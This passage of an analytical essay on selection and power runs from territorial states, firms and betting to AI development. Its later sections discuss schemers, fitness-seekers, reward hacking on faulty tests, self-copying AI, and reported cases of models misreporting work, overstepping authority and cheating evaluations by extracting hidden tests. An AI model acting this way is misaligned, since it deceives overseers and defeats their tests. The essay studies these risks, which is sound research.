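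Spruyt thinks the territorial states won because their rulers could make their subjects follow common rules. The French kings cut the number of mints from roughly 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century, so merchants had fewer kinds of coin to deal with. In the Hansa, each town could gain by manipulating its own weights and measures, and every attempt to agree on a common standard or currency failed. Some towns also stayed out of the league's wars and left the others to bear the cost. Kings standardised coins and courts to win the towns' support and raise more tax, but the result was a richer economy that could pay for larger wars.

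Sovereign rulers could also make promises that outsiders believed. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign the Hansa's peace treaty with England, but the league still insisted that those towns were entitled to the English concessions. When English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns, so that they could tell which ships had the privileges, the league refused. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 the princes refused to recognise the Hansa, although Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck took part as individual cities. Each was far weaker than the league had been at its strongest, but each had a government that could make commitments for a definite territory.

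States with better-organised economies outcompeted their rivals, but people also chose between the alternatives. German princes copied the administration of territorial states, and towns left the league for the protection of a ruler. The kings wanted revenue and the merchants wanted reliable coins and contracts, but none of them had to want a continent of sovereign states for one to emerge.

Part of the advantage seems to have come from being a reliable partner, and power accompanied it. In Sober's terms, this was selection of power. There was also selection for power, since states with orderly finances could bring more resources to a war. Spruyt's evidence does not show how large each part was. He compares only three kinds of organisation on one continent, and he accepts that new trade routes, ocean-going ships and even the migration of the herring may have contributed to the decline of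 the Hansa and the Italian cities.

### Which states die?

After the territorial state had displaced its rivals, territorial states could still eliminate one another. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count in *The Return of Conquest?*, one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, more than forty in all, at a time when the world had about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all the states of that period died violently at some point, which is enough turnover for selection to have had a large effect.

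If selection favoured power, weak states should have died more often than strong ones. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found the relationship between power and survival "tenuous". Location was a better predictor. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival fears that the other will seize the country between them and neither can convincingly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

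Diplomatic standing also mattered. African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the colonial powers were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Fazal describes how Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, a pattern that often preceded invasion. As in Spruyt's account, a state's survival depended partly on whether other governments recognised it as one of their own kind.

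A defender of Schmookler could reply that these data start too late. By 1816 the weakest kinds of society had already disappeared from much of the world, and a trait that nearly all survivors share cannot predict which of them will disappear next. Similarly, if every bakery in a town has reserves, having reserves can't explain why one closes and another doesn't. The reply has some force, but the states of the nineteenth century still ranged from tiny principalities to the Russian Empire. Strong selection for power should have had a clearer effect in such a varied population.

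State death is also often temporary, unlike biological death. About half the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Conquest removed Poland's government, and the country was absent from the map for more than a century, but people who wanted a Polish state remained, and the state eventually reappeared.

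After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter and which the United States, as the strongest country, had an interest in enforcing. She also mentions nuclear weapons and the growth of trade, which made conquest more dangerous and less profitable. She warned in 2022 that the norm might not survive if Russia got away with absorbing Ukraine.

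A later study, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), raises doubts about how far the norm explains the change. It looks only at the developing world and does not find the decline there among sovereign states. It does find one among "territorial contenders", which hold territory much as states do but are not recognised as states. This is odd, because the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. Much of the improvement in the original data may therefore come from richer countries, which had other reasons to stop conquering one another.

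### Survival without foresight

Firms close much more often than states die, and economists have long disagreed about what those closures select for. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot choose the action with the highest profit, because each action might lead to many different profits and the firm learns which only afterwards. But firms that make losses eventually close, whatever their owners were trying to do. Alchian compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, all the cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned ahead, even though they picked it at random.

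Economists can therefore sometimes predict how an industry will change without knowing what anybody in it wants. Suppose wages rise and every owner says he never adjusts his workforce. The firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the industry will come to use less labour anyway. Alchian, however, expected owners to experiment and to copy successful rivals, and he treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity.

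Milton Friedman used the idea in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns against the complaint that managers do no such calculation. He observed that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as it could get. Firms, he argued, can likewise behave as if they were maximising returns, whether they act from calculation, habit or chance, because those whose behaviour fits the assumption will prosper and expand, while the rest will lose resources. Similarly, one could say that surviving firms behave as if they wanted power, whether they are run by an ambitious founder, an unambitious committee or an AI system.

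Alchian's argument supports a somewhat weaker claim, that a firm needs to do better than its actual rivals. It can do that and still fall far short of the best that anyone could do. A bakery that wastes a quarter of its flour will do well if every other bakery in town wastes a third.

Sidney Winter found a deeper problem in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection requires retention, meaning that a firm must keep a stable routine as it grows. Friedman had included chance among the possible causes of good decisions, but firms that decide by chance, like the bakers who toss a coin every January, lack retention. In later work with Richard Nelson, Winter gave routines the role that genes have in biology.

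Profit must also lead to growth. An owner who runs the best bakery in town and spends the profits on sailing will stay in business, but her methods won't spread unless others copy them. Selection also tests a routine only in conditions that occur. Firms may keep a ruinous rule for handling panics through thirty quiet years, and selection won't remove it until a panic comes. To explain a firm's power by selection, one therefore has to identify the routine that brought it, and show that the firm kept to the routine and grew because of it rather than through a single lucky purchase, such as a mill.

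### A bet on a biased coin

A repeated bet shows how much wealth can depend on a routine. A coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a player who bets on heads gains his stake if he wins and loses it otherwise. Each player starts with £1,000 and bets a fixed fraction of his current wealth every round.

Someone who stakes 20 per cent multiplies his wealth by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. In a long game about six rounds in ten are heads, so his wealth grows by a typical factor of

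1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 = 1.020 per round,

or about 2 per cent. For someone who stakes 60 per cent the factor is

1.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 = 0.919 per round,

a loss of about 8 per cent (8.5 per cent if one measures it as a continuous rate). He wins more on every head than the cautious player does, but a single tail takes away 60 per cent of what he has, and he needs almost two heads in a row to recover from it.

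| Stake each round | Average gain per round | Typical growth per round | £1,000 after 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | about +2% | about £7,490 |
| 60% | 12% | about −8% | about 21 pence |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first tail | nothing |

The second column shows the average gain over all possible outcomes, weighted by their chances. This average rises with the stake, so a player who wants to maximise his expected wealth should stake everything every time. His chance of still having any money after ten rounds is then 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent, and the average is high only because he would have an enormous fortune in that case.

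Staking 20 per cent of wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth of any fixed fraction. If the player stakes a fraction f, the logarithm of his wealth grows on average by 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f) per round. This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Above about 39 per cent, the average growth is negative, so his wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is in his favour.

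The player who stakes 20 per cent may have little interest in money. Perhaps he is following his grandmother's advice never to risk more than a fifth of what he has. A greedy player who calculates the best stake for the long run will choose the same one, and his wealth will grow at the same rate. Staking a fifth therefore builds wealth whatever the player's reason for doing it, while a player who tries to maximise his expected wealth in every round ends up with nothing.

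In a large population, the reckless can look successful for a while. Suppose a million people each bet everything they have on separate coins, round after round, with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, about 6,000 of them will still be playing, each with 1,024 times the original stake. Anyone who interviewed the richest players at that point would hear only from people who had risked everything. By the twenty-seventh round, we would expect about one player to be left, and soon afterwards none.

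### What markets reward

In a financial market people bet on the same events, and mostly against each other. In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked which traders accumulate the wealth in such a market. Suppose two traders have equal wealth and bet on the 60 per cent coin. One knows the true chance, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides all her wealth between tickets that pay out on heads and tickets that pay out on tails, in proportion to how likely she thinks each outcome is. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's rises by a fifth after heads and falls by a fifth after tails, the same factors as for the player who staked 20 per cent. After 60 heads and 40 tails, she owns about 88 per cent of their combined wealth.

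This assumes that both traders spend the same share of their wealth. If the accurate trader spends 3 per cent of her wealth each round and the other spends nothing, her 2 per cent advantage is too small to make up the difference, and she gradually loses market share. Blume and Easley showed that even when the traders save equally, a trader with correct beliefs whose attitude to risk leads her to bet differently can lose out to one with mistaken beliefs.

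*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) models traders who plan their saving as well as their bets. It assumes complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible outcome, and an economy whose total output stays within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on the traders' beliefs and their patience, meaning how much they value later consumption compared with consumption now. Attitudes to risk no longer matter. Among equally patient traders, those with less accurate beliefs eventually lose practically everything to those with more accurate ones.

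Real markets are incomplete, since people cannot insure against most of what might happen to their careers or countries. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, traders with mistaken beliefs may survive and even prosper. One reason is that a mistaken belief can lead someone to save more. If shares in a single farm are the only investment available, somebody who overestimates the harvest may save more than a neighbour who judges it correctly, and so become richer.

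All the traders in these models have goals, so the models are not examples of wealth growing without goals. But wanting wealth for its own sake gives a trader no separate advantage. A miser and a parent who saves for her grandchildren do equally well if they are equally patient and accurate.

### When selection does not favour power

Power usually takes resources to maintain, and selection favours it only where the benefit outweighs what it uses up. Suppose that bakeries with reserves increase in number by 3 per cent a year, while those without put all their money into new shops and increase by 5 per cent. Every so often, a bad year closes 30 per cent of the bakeries without reserves and none of the others. The two kinds do equally well in the long run if bad years come once every eighteen or nineteen years. If bad years are rarer, the bakeries without reserves will gradually outnumber the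 others, although they are weaker in every crisis. Armies, legal departments and lobbyists also drain resources from whoever maintains them in years when nobody needs them.

Small variants may also spread faster than powerful ones. Imagine a town with one bread factory and one market stall, where the factory is fifty times as powerful as the stall. Financing and building another factory takes ten years, so the number of factories doubles every decade, while the number of stalls doubles every three years. After thirty years there are 8 factories and 1,024 stalls. Each factory is as powerful as before and none has closed, but the factories' share of total power has fallen from 98 to 28 per cent, and the average power of a bakery business has fallen from 25.5 times that of a stall to about 1.4 times. Schmookler's weaker tribes could not outgrow the powerful ones in this way because they were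 all competing for the same land, and the conqueror grew at the others' expense.

Selection is also weak where rivals seldom die. If weak states survive as reliably as strong ones and leave as many successors, selection does not make them rarer. Their rulers also lose one reason to imitate strong states, because weakness no longer endangers their own. Fazal reports an argument by the political scientist Boaz Atzili that secure borders have had this effect since 1945. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to defend his country against its neighbours, which left him freer to extract its resources for himself. He enriched himself deliberately, while ruling a state that conquest might have eliminated a century earlier.

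## What changes when people do the selecting?

Nobody decided which tribes or bakeries should survive, but people usually do decide which AI models survive. A company trains several versions, tests them, sells one and drops the others. If a trait spreads among its models, the explanation is selection, but also partly the company's goals. The company may still get traits it didn't want. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs, for example, also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In Sober's terms, there was selection for flat faces and selection of breathing trouble.

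### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would shape AI systems even while people were building them, and that it would favour selfish ones. He first argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Companies build many AI systems with different abilities and constraints, so there is variation. They base new systems on old ones, and even when they train a system from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked before, so there is retention. Users adopt some systems much more widely than others, so there is differential fitness.

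He then asked which traits would spread. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but the second has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other firms copy the second firm. Or suppose one office can switch off its AI system instantly, while another depends on its system for wages, orders and repairs. The second office will keep its system longer. Firms that check every decision also fall behind firms that let AI systems decide, so the systems gain control over money and staff without seeking it.

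"Selfish" describes behaviour in this argument, not intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs, so that their mother will mate again sooner, leaves more offspring whatever its state of mind. Hendrycks similarly calls an AI system selfish in many cases where it takes over a worker's job, because the system spreads at someone's expense. But by that standard, the spreadsheet was also selfish when it replaced clerks. To conclude that AI systems will deceive people or resist shutdown, one also has to show that selection favours those traits.

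### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that these are only minimal. Both a breeding programme for lapdogs and a pack of wolves meet them. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places populations on several scales from more to less Darwinian. These include how accurately variants are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on a variant's own features rather than on accident.

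AI systems don't closely fit the typical Darwinian case. Engineers can redesign a system in one large step, whereas organisms mostly change in small ones. Companies also borrow one another's ideas, which makes it harder to trace which systems descend from which. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection, but that is doubtful, because borrowing can also help a useful trait spread faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation.

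Foresight is the scale that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Engineers influence which variants arise and, more importantly, which ones survive. If a dog breeder refuses to breed from dogs that bite, biting lowers a dog's fitness and the breed becomes gentler. Biologists usually count animals as domesticated when people control their reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. AI systems undergo it in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but only blind selection tends to produce selfish animals.

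Selection by people doesn't guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill while keeping complete control over their copying. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators impose standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer in a competitive industry.

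These examples refute the claim that competition always erodes safety, but they are a weaker guide to AI. Plane crashes are public and investigators can usually find the cause, whereas a customer may never notice that an AI system has misreported its work. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well. They point out that people bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding genetics. But because of that ignorance, potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

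### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder selection from ecosystem selection, a distinction close to the one between domestication and blind selection. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control copying, whereas in ecosystem selection nobody does either and fitness emerges from an open environment. *Evolvable AI* argues that several lines of AI research are moving from breeder selection towards ecosystem selection.

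Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, shows what ecosystem selection can produce from short, simple programs. The programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer and compete for memory and processing time. Random errors change some of the copies, and the system deletes programs when the memory fills up. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, and set no target for its descendants. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had no copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Later programs exploited the parasites in turn.

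None of these programs had a goal. Parasites spread because a shorter program takes less time to copy and nothing prevented it from running its neighbour's code. They were less powerful than their ancestor in one respect, since they couldn't reproduce alone. Ecosystem selection can therefore produce exploitation without producing generally powerful agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to AI agents that write software. According to Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, the system starts with an agent that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks one agent from the population, has the language model make one change to it, and tests the new version on coding problems. The agents are themselves code, so a version that is better at coding may also be better at producing improved successors.

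Müller and colleagues see this machine as a step towards ecosystem selection. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* because people chose the tests. An agent's chance of having successors depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. Boudry is right about this machine, because it selects agents by fixed criteria even though their variation is open-ended.

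Other researchers have also begun to loosen the criteria. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation evolves alongside the agent. Its designers wanted to avoid a fixed test because an agent stops improving once it has learned everything the test can distinguish. They built the system and can stop it, but they do not fix in advance every standard that later agents must meet. People can therefore give up some control over the criteria while keeping control over copying. This makes it harder to say when breeder selection has ended, so Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026).

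### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Cows bred to solve puzzles would eventually become harder to contain. AI companies select for cognitive capacity, the trait that lets people control cows and sheep. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* presents this as the central difference between the two kinds of breeding.

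Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Engineers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far surpass the best human players, but they are no harder to control. He argues that a wish to survive or dominate does not come with ability, and must either be programmed directly or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be highly capable and still controllable. However, a chess program considers only positions on the board. An AI agent that writes software and works with company accounts is more like the puzzle-solving cow, because some of the skills that make it useful would also help it get around restrictions. Boudry is right that a skill is not a motive, but his list of possible origins for such a motive leaves out ordinary training. A system might learn to work around obstacles because doing so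 earned reward, even though nobody programmed the habit and no blind selection took place.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, so thousands of people with different purposes affect which versions spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

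Boudry replies that domestication usually happened without central control too. Medieval farmers had no central programme for improving crops, and dogs became very diverse because countless owners with different preferences bred them. He expects that having many breeders will make AI systems less likely to all become selfish in the same way. He adds that a criminal who selects for a harmful trait is still pursuing a human purpose, so the harm does not come from blind selection.

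But different preferences cancel out only where they conflict. Suppose half of all users copy the more formal assistants and the other half copy the more casual ones. In the Price equation, the covariance between formality and fitness is then zero over the whole population, and average formality stays the same. If both halves also prefer assistants that keep trying until they finish a task, the covariance between persistence and fitness is positive in each half and in the whole population. Persistence will spread almost as if there were only one breeder. Whether many breeders make AI systems safer therefore depends on which traits nearly all of them want.

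### When breeders can see only behaviour

The disagreement continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Boudry had objected that Müller and colleagues overstated how close AI was to a dangerous form of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that selection can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

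Suppose a version fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, and its developers test it on 10,000 tasks. The chance that they see no such failure is

0.99999^10,000 = 0.905,

or about 90 per cent. If customers then give the system ten million tasks, it will fail about a hundred times. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the developers would have to run about 300,000 tests. And if this version is slightly better at ordinary work than a version that never fails in this way, they will choose the dangerous one nine times out of ten, even though they want a safe system.

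This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of ordinary use. Developers can do better by creating situations in which a failure is likely, or by examining the network's internal workings, but they will do worse if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. A dog breeder also judges by behaviour, but a dog that bites very rarely can harm only the few people it meets, whereas a company can run the same flawed model in many places at once.

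Deception could make the breeders' task harder still. Müller and colleagues argued in their original paper that AI models already showed deceptive abilities that survived ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks it premature to call this deception. A language model learns from human writing, so if somebody puts it in a story about a rogue AI, it will tend to continue the story. He adds that such behaviour lowers a model's fitness, because AI companies retrain their models when they find it.

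Boudry and Friederich argued that if an AI system hides its selfish aims to pass selection, it already has those aims, so the deception can't explain where they came from. This is a fair objection to some accounts, but deceptive behaviour can also spread without any hidden aim. Suppose some versions happen to leave their mistakes out of their reports. Testers who can't check the work will rate those versions more highly and copy them more often. After several rounds, most versions might misreport their work, even though no version or tester intended this.

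Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say that this ability did not evolve but could allow ecosystem selection to begin. The copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably reproduce outside human control one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and doubts that it would be catastrophic.

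### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of breeder selection. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking first.

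According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. Stopping to ask permission leaves more work unfinished, but an assistant that never stops may do things its user would have forbidden.

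When OpenAI withheld the model, it selected against overstepping and misreporting but did not necessarily remove their causes. The company reportedly kept the base model, the network that later training turns into a finished assistant, to train it further. If so, it kept whatever abilities and tendencies that network already had, and it could reuse the methods that had made the assistant more persistent. In terms of the Price equation, refusing to release a version affects which variants are copied, while further training changes a variant within its lineage.

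The effect of further training on the causes depends on how the company judges success. Training might produce a model that stays within its instructions and reports its work accurately, or one that oversteps only in situations the tests don't cover. Either model would pass the tests and so count as fit in the company's selection environment.

Boudry's account fits the decision well, since a company found traits it did not want in a model and refused to distribute it. But the case is also evidence against a simple trend towards better-behaved models, because this one was worse than its predecessor in the respects that mattered most. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. A model can therefore reach customers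 even if it does worse than older models on such a test.

The decision is also weak evidence against Hendrycks, because his argument is about many rounds of competition. OpenAI gave up an October release when several AI companies were calling for caution. A harder test would be whether it made the same choice after losing customers to a rival whose model oversteps more often and finishes more work.

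### Is a buyer a breeder?

A company that decides which of its own models to train and release is selecting deliberately, as a breeder does. Its intentions explain why it favours a trait it tests for, such as accurate reporting, but they do not explain side effects it never noticed, even though it made every choice.

Customers' choices resemble what Darwin called "unconscious selection", which he placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A farmer who keeps his best sheep and eats the others may gradually change the breed without meaning to. Someone who chooses the assistant that finishes the most work intends to make a good purchase, not to change what later assistants will be like. Boudry and Friederich count a market as guided selection because buyers have preferences. But those preferences don't give buyers control over copying, which stays with the seller. A purchase becomes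 part of breeding when the seller uses sales figures to decide what to build next, because someone can then notice an unwanted trait and refuse to copy it.

| Setting | Who sets the criteria | Who controls copying | What somebody intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company chooses among its own models | The company | The company | The traits it tests for |
| Customers choose among companies' models | Each customer, for one purchase | The companies | A good purchase |
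| Users alter and share an open-weight model | Each user | Nobody | A version that suits the user |
| Programs compete in Tierra | Nobody | Nobody within the simulation | Nothing about which program wins |

A rival that imitates a successful model is breeding its own line of models. But it is also part of the selection environment for the company it competes with, as a run of bad years was for the bakeries. Suppose five companies would all prefer to sell cautious agents, but each expects to lose its customers if it alone does so. All five may then sell bolder agents. Intentions explain each company's decision, but none of the companies wanted bold agents to spread.

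In that market, no company could stop bold agents from spreading on its own, because if it withdrew its agent, customers could buy from the other four. If a company had no rivals, its directors could end the spread by deciding to stop selling bold agents. In Tierra, Ray's opinion of parasites didn't affect how well they did unless he rewrote the rules or switched off the machine.

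## Can selection produce agents that want power?

Bold agents could take over that market without wanting anything for themselves. But selection can also produce agents that have goals. Selection then explains how an agent came to have its goals, and those goals explain what it does next.

Animals are a familiar example of selection producing agents with goals. A fox steals a hen because it is hungry, not because it wants descendants. It gets hungry because foxes with an appetite left more descendants than foxes without one. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls such drives "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Pain and fear similarly protect it from injuries and predators. These mechanisms can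 fail, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, and evolution has added others that correct them or act earlier. For example, an animal that can imagine the pain of a thorn bush walks round it.

Animals that live in groups also compete for scarce food, and the strongest eats first. Heylighen traces the drive for rank to this competition, and thinks the same instinct leads people to pursue wealth and status. If so, selection has produced a desire for power for its own sake. People now act on that desire in settings different from those in which it evolved. It can keep someone in party politics for forty years, for example, whether or not it brings him more children. To predict what he will do next, we need to know what he wants rather than how such desires helped his ancestors.

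Heylighen doesn't expect AI systems to acquire a drive for power. People select them for usefulness, so he expects them to be submissive and flattering rather than domineering. He is probably right that training won't recreate an animal's instinct for dominance. But he also describes reinforcement learning, in which a system's successes strengthen whatever produced them, as a form of vicarious selection. Developers hope to reward usefulness, but they actually reward a test result or somebody's approval, and a system might come to want those instead. An agent that wants approval would benefit from power over the person who gives it.

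### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to predict which motives training will produce. The variants under selection are cognitive patterns, pieces of computation inside a network that affect what it does. A habit of checking one's work and a desire for high scores would both be cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Selection therefore happens among the patterns inside one AI model, as well as among the models a company might release.

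A coding agent might earn reward by passing automatic tests and by scoring well with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate its work. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the possible consequences of an agent's actions as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For the coding agent, the graph starts with actions such as fixing a bug, writing in the answer that a test expects, or adding a flattering sentence to its report. These actions affect the test results and the reward model's score, which together determine the reward. Reward strengthens the patterns behind the actions, and those patterns then influence what the model does in deployment, when people put it to work. The graph continues to whatever that influence could bring about, including long-term power.

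An agent trained to write code could want to write correct code or to pass the tests. Suppose that ten tests in every hundred are faulty and reject correct code. An agent acting only on the first motive passes 90 tests. An agent acting on the second writes in the expected answers where it has to, and passes all 100. If each motive's share of influence grows in proportion to the reward it earns, as a type's share of successors does in the Price equation, the ratio of the first motive's influence to the second's falls by a tenth every round. After 22 rounds it is about a tenth of what it was. Real training adjusts a vast number of connections at once and won't follow these figures, but faulty tests would still favour the motive to pass tests.

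Developers can weaken this effect without finding every faulty test. In inoculation prompting, they tell the AI during training that it may exploit the tests. An AI that wants to follow instructions can then earn as much reward as one that wants to pass tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, in which Mallen extends the model, mentions this technique as one reason training may still produce agents with the motives developers intended.

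### Three families of motive

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could each lead an agent to earn as much reward as possible, including those of fitness-seekers and schemers. Fitness-seekers want to win selection, or want something close to it in the graph, such as reward. Schemers have a long-term goal, further along the graph, that power would serve, so they try to win selection to gain influence later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, which is part of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for taking scheming seriously.

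The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. Such a coding agent might like tidy programs, hard-code answers when a test looks broken, and flatter whoever reads its reports. It has no general desire for reward, but together these habits earn a lot of reward on its training tasks.

In the example, agents from all three families pass 100 tests. In Sober's terms, there is selection for that behaviour but only selection of the motives behind it. Schemers and fitness-seekers therefore get the same reward, so selection by reward can't change their proportions. The outcome depends instead on what Mallen calls "implicit priors", such as which patterns a network can learn most easily.

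After deployment, the motives could lead to very different behaviour. Two kinds of fitness-seeker have separate rows in the table because they would treat power so differently.

| Motive | What the agent wants | How it would probably treat power |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward for the current task | It takes control of the scoring if it can, but has no use for power that arrives after the task |
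| Influence-seeking | To keep its influence over the model's work | It avoids anything that would get it withdrawn, and may take power once nobody can stop it |
| Scheming | A long-term goal | It weakens oversight and shapes later models so that it can gain more power |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Many small things that earned reward | It gains power where an old habit happens to bring it |

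How much power a reward-seeker would want depends on what it thinks the current episode includes. In reinforcement learning, an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. If the episode ends after an hour of programming, the agent has little time to overpower anyone, and it gains nothing from a plan that succeeds next year. Redwood Research considers a takeover attempt much more plausible if the agent regards its whole deployment as one long episode.

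An agent could also care about less than an episode. Many training methods strengthen an action at time t according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is again the weight of each step relative to the one before. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, so an agent that cares only about the return from its current action behaves like any other reward-seeker. If developers instead judge each action separately, such an agent would find it hard to seize power, because no single action is likely to be enough. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that gained control of the rewards could easily reward the earlier actions that had helped it do so.

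### Would training strip away a schemer's reasoning?

A schemer behaves well in training because it expects selection to bring it power, which it wants for its long-term goal. It would stop trying to be selected if something else served that goal better. In training nothing else does, so the agent never uses this second part of its reasoning. Redwood Research suggests that the unused part might weaken or never develop. A schemer that lost its reasons for seeking selection in this way would become a fitness-seeker, which wants selection as an end in itself.

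Redwood Research points out that the same argument counts against influence-seekers. These agents are prepared to win selection by means other than high reward, but most of training gives them no chance to do so. Evaluations outside training may favour agents with this flexibility, but they would also favour schemers.

Reasoning that a network doesn't use may also survive training. Training changes the parts of a network that affect its results, so a part that never affects them could stay unchanged, unless learning something else overwrites it or the training method penalises unnecessary connections. Whether training removes such reasoning depends on how particular networks learn, which the causal graph doesn't show.

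Another objection, from the online discussion of Redwood Research's essay, is that fitness-seekers may have little advantage over mixtures of narrower motives, even though a single goal is simple and applies to every task. A coding agent that wants to do well in evaluations still has to learn how to repair programs, and the desire is a very small part of what it needs. If the desire saves the network hardly any learning, there is little reason to expect it. This objection seems most persuasive for agents that train on a narrow range of tasks, where a few habits are enough. The more the tasks vary, the more often a habit from one will fail in the next, and the more an agent gains by working out what the scorer rewards.

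### The cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, June 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

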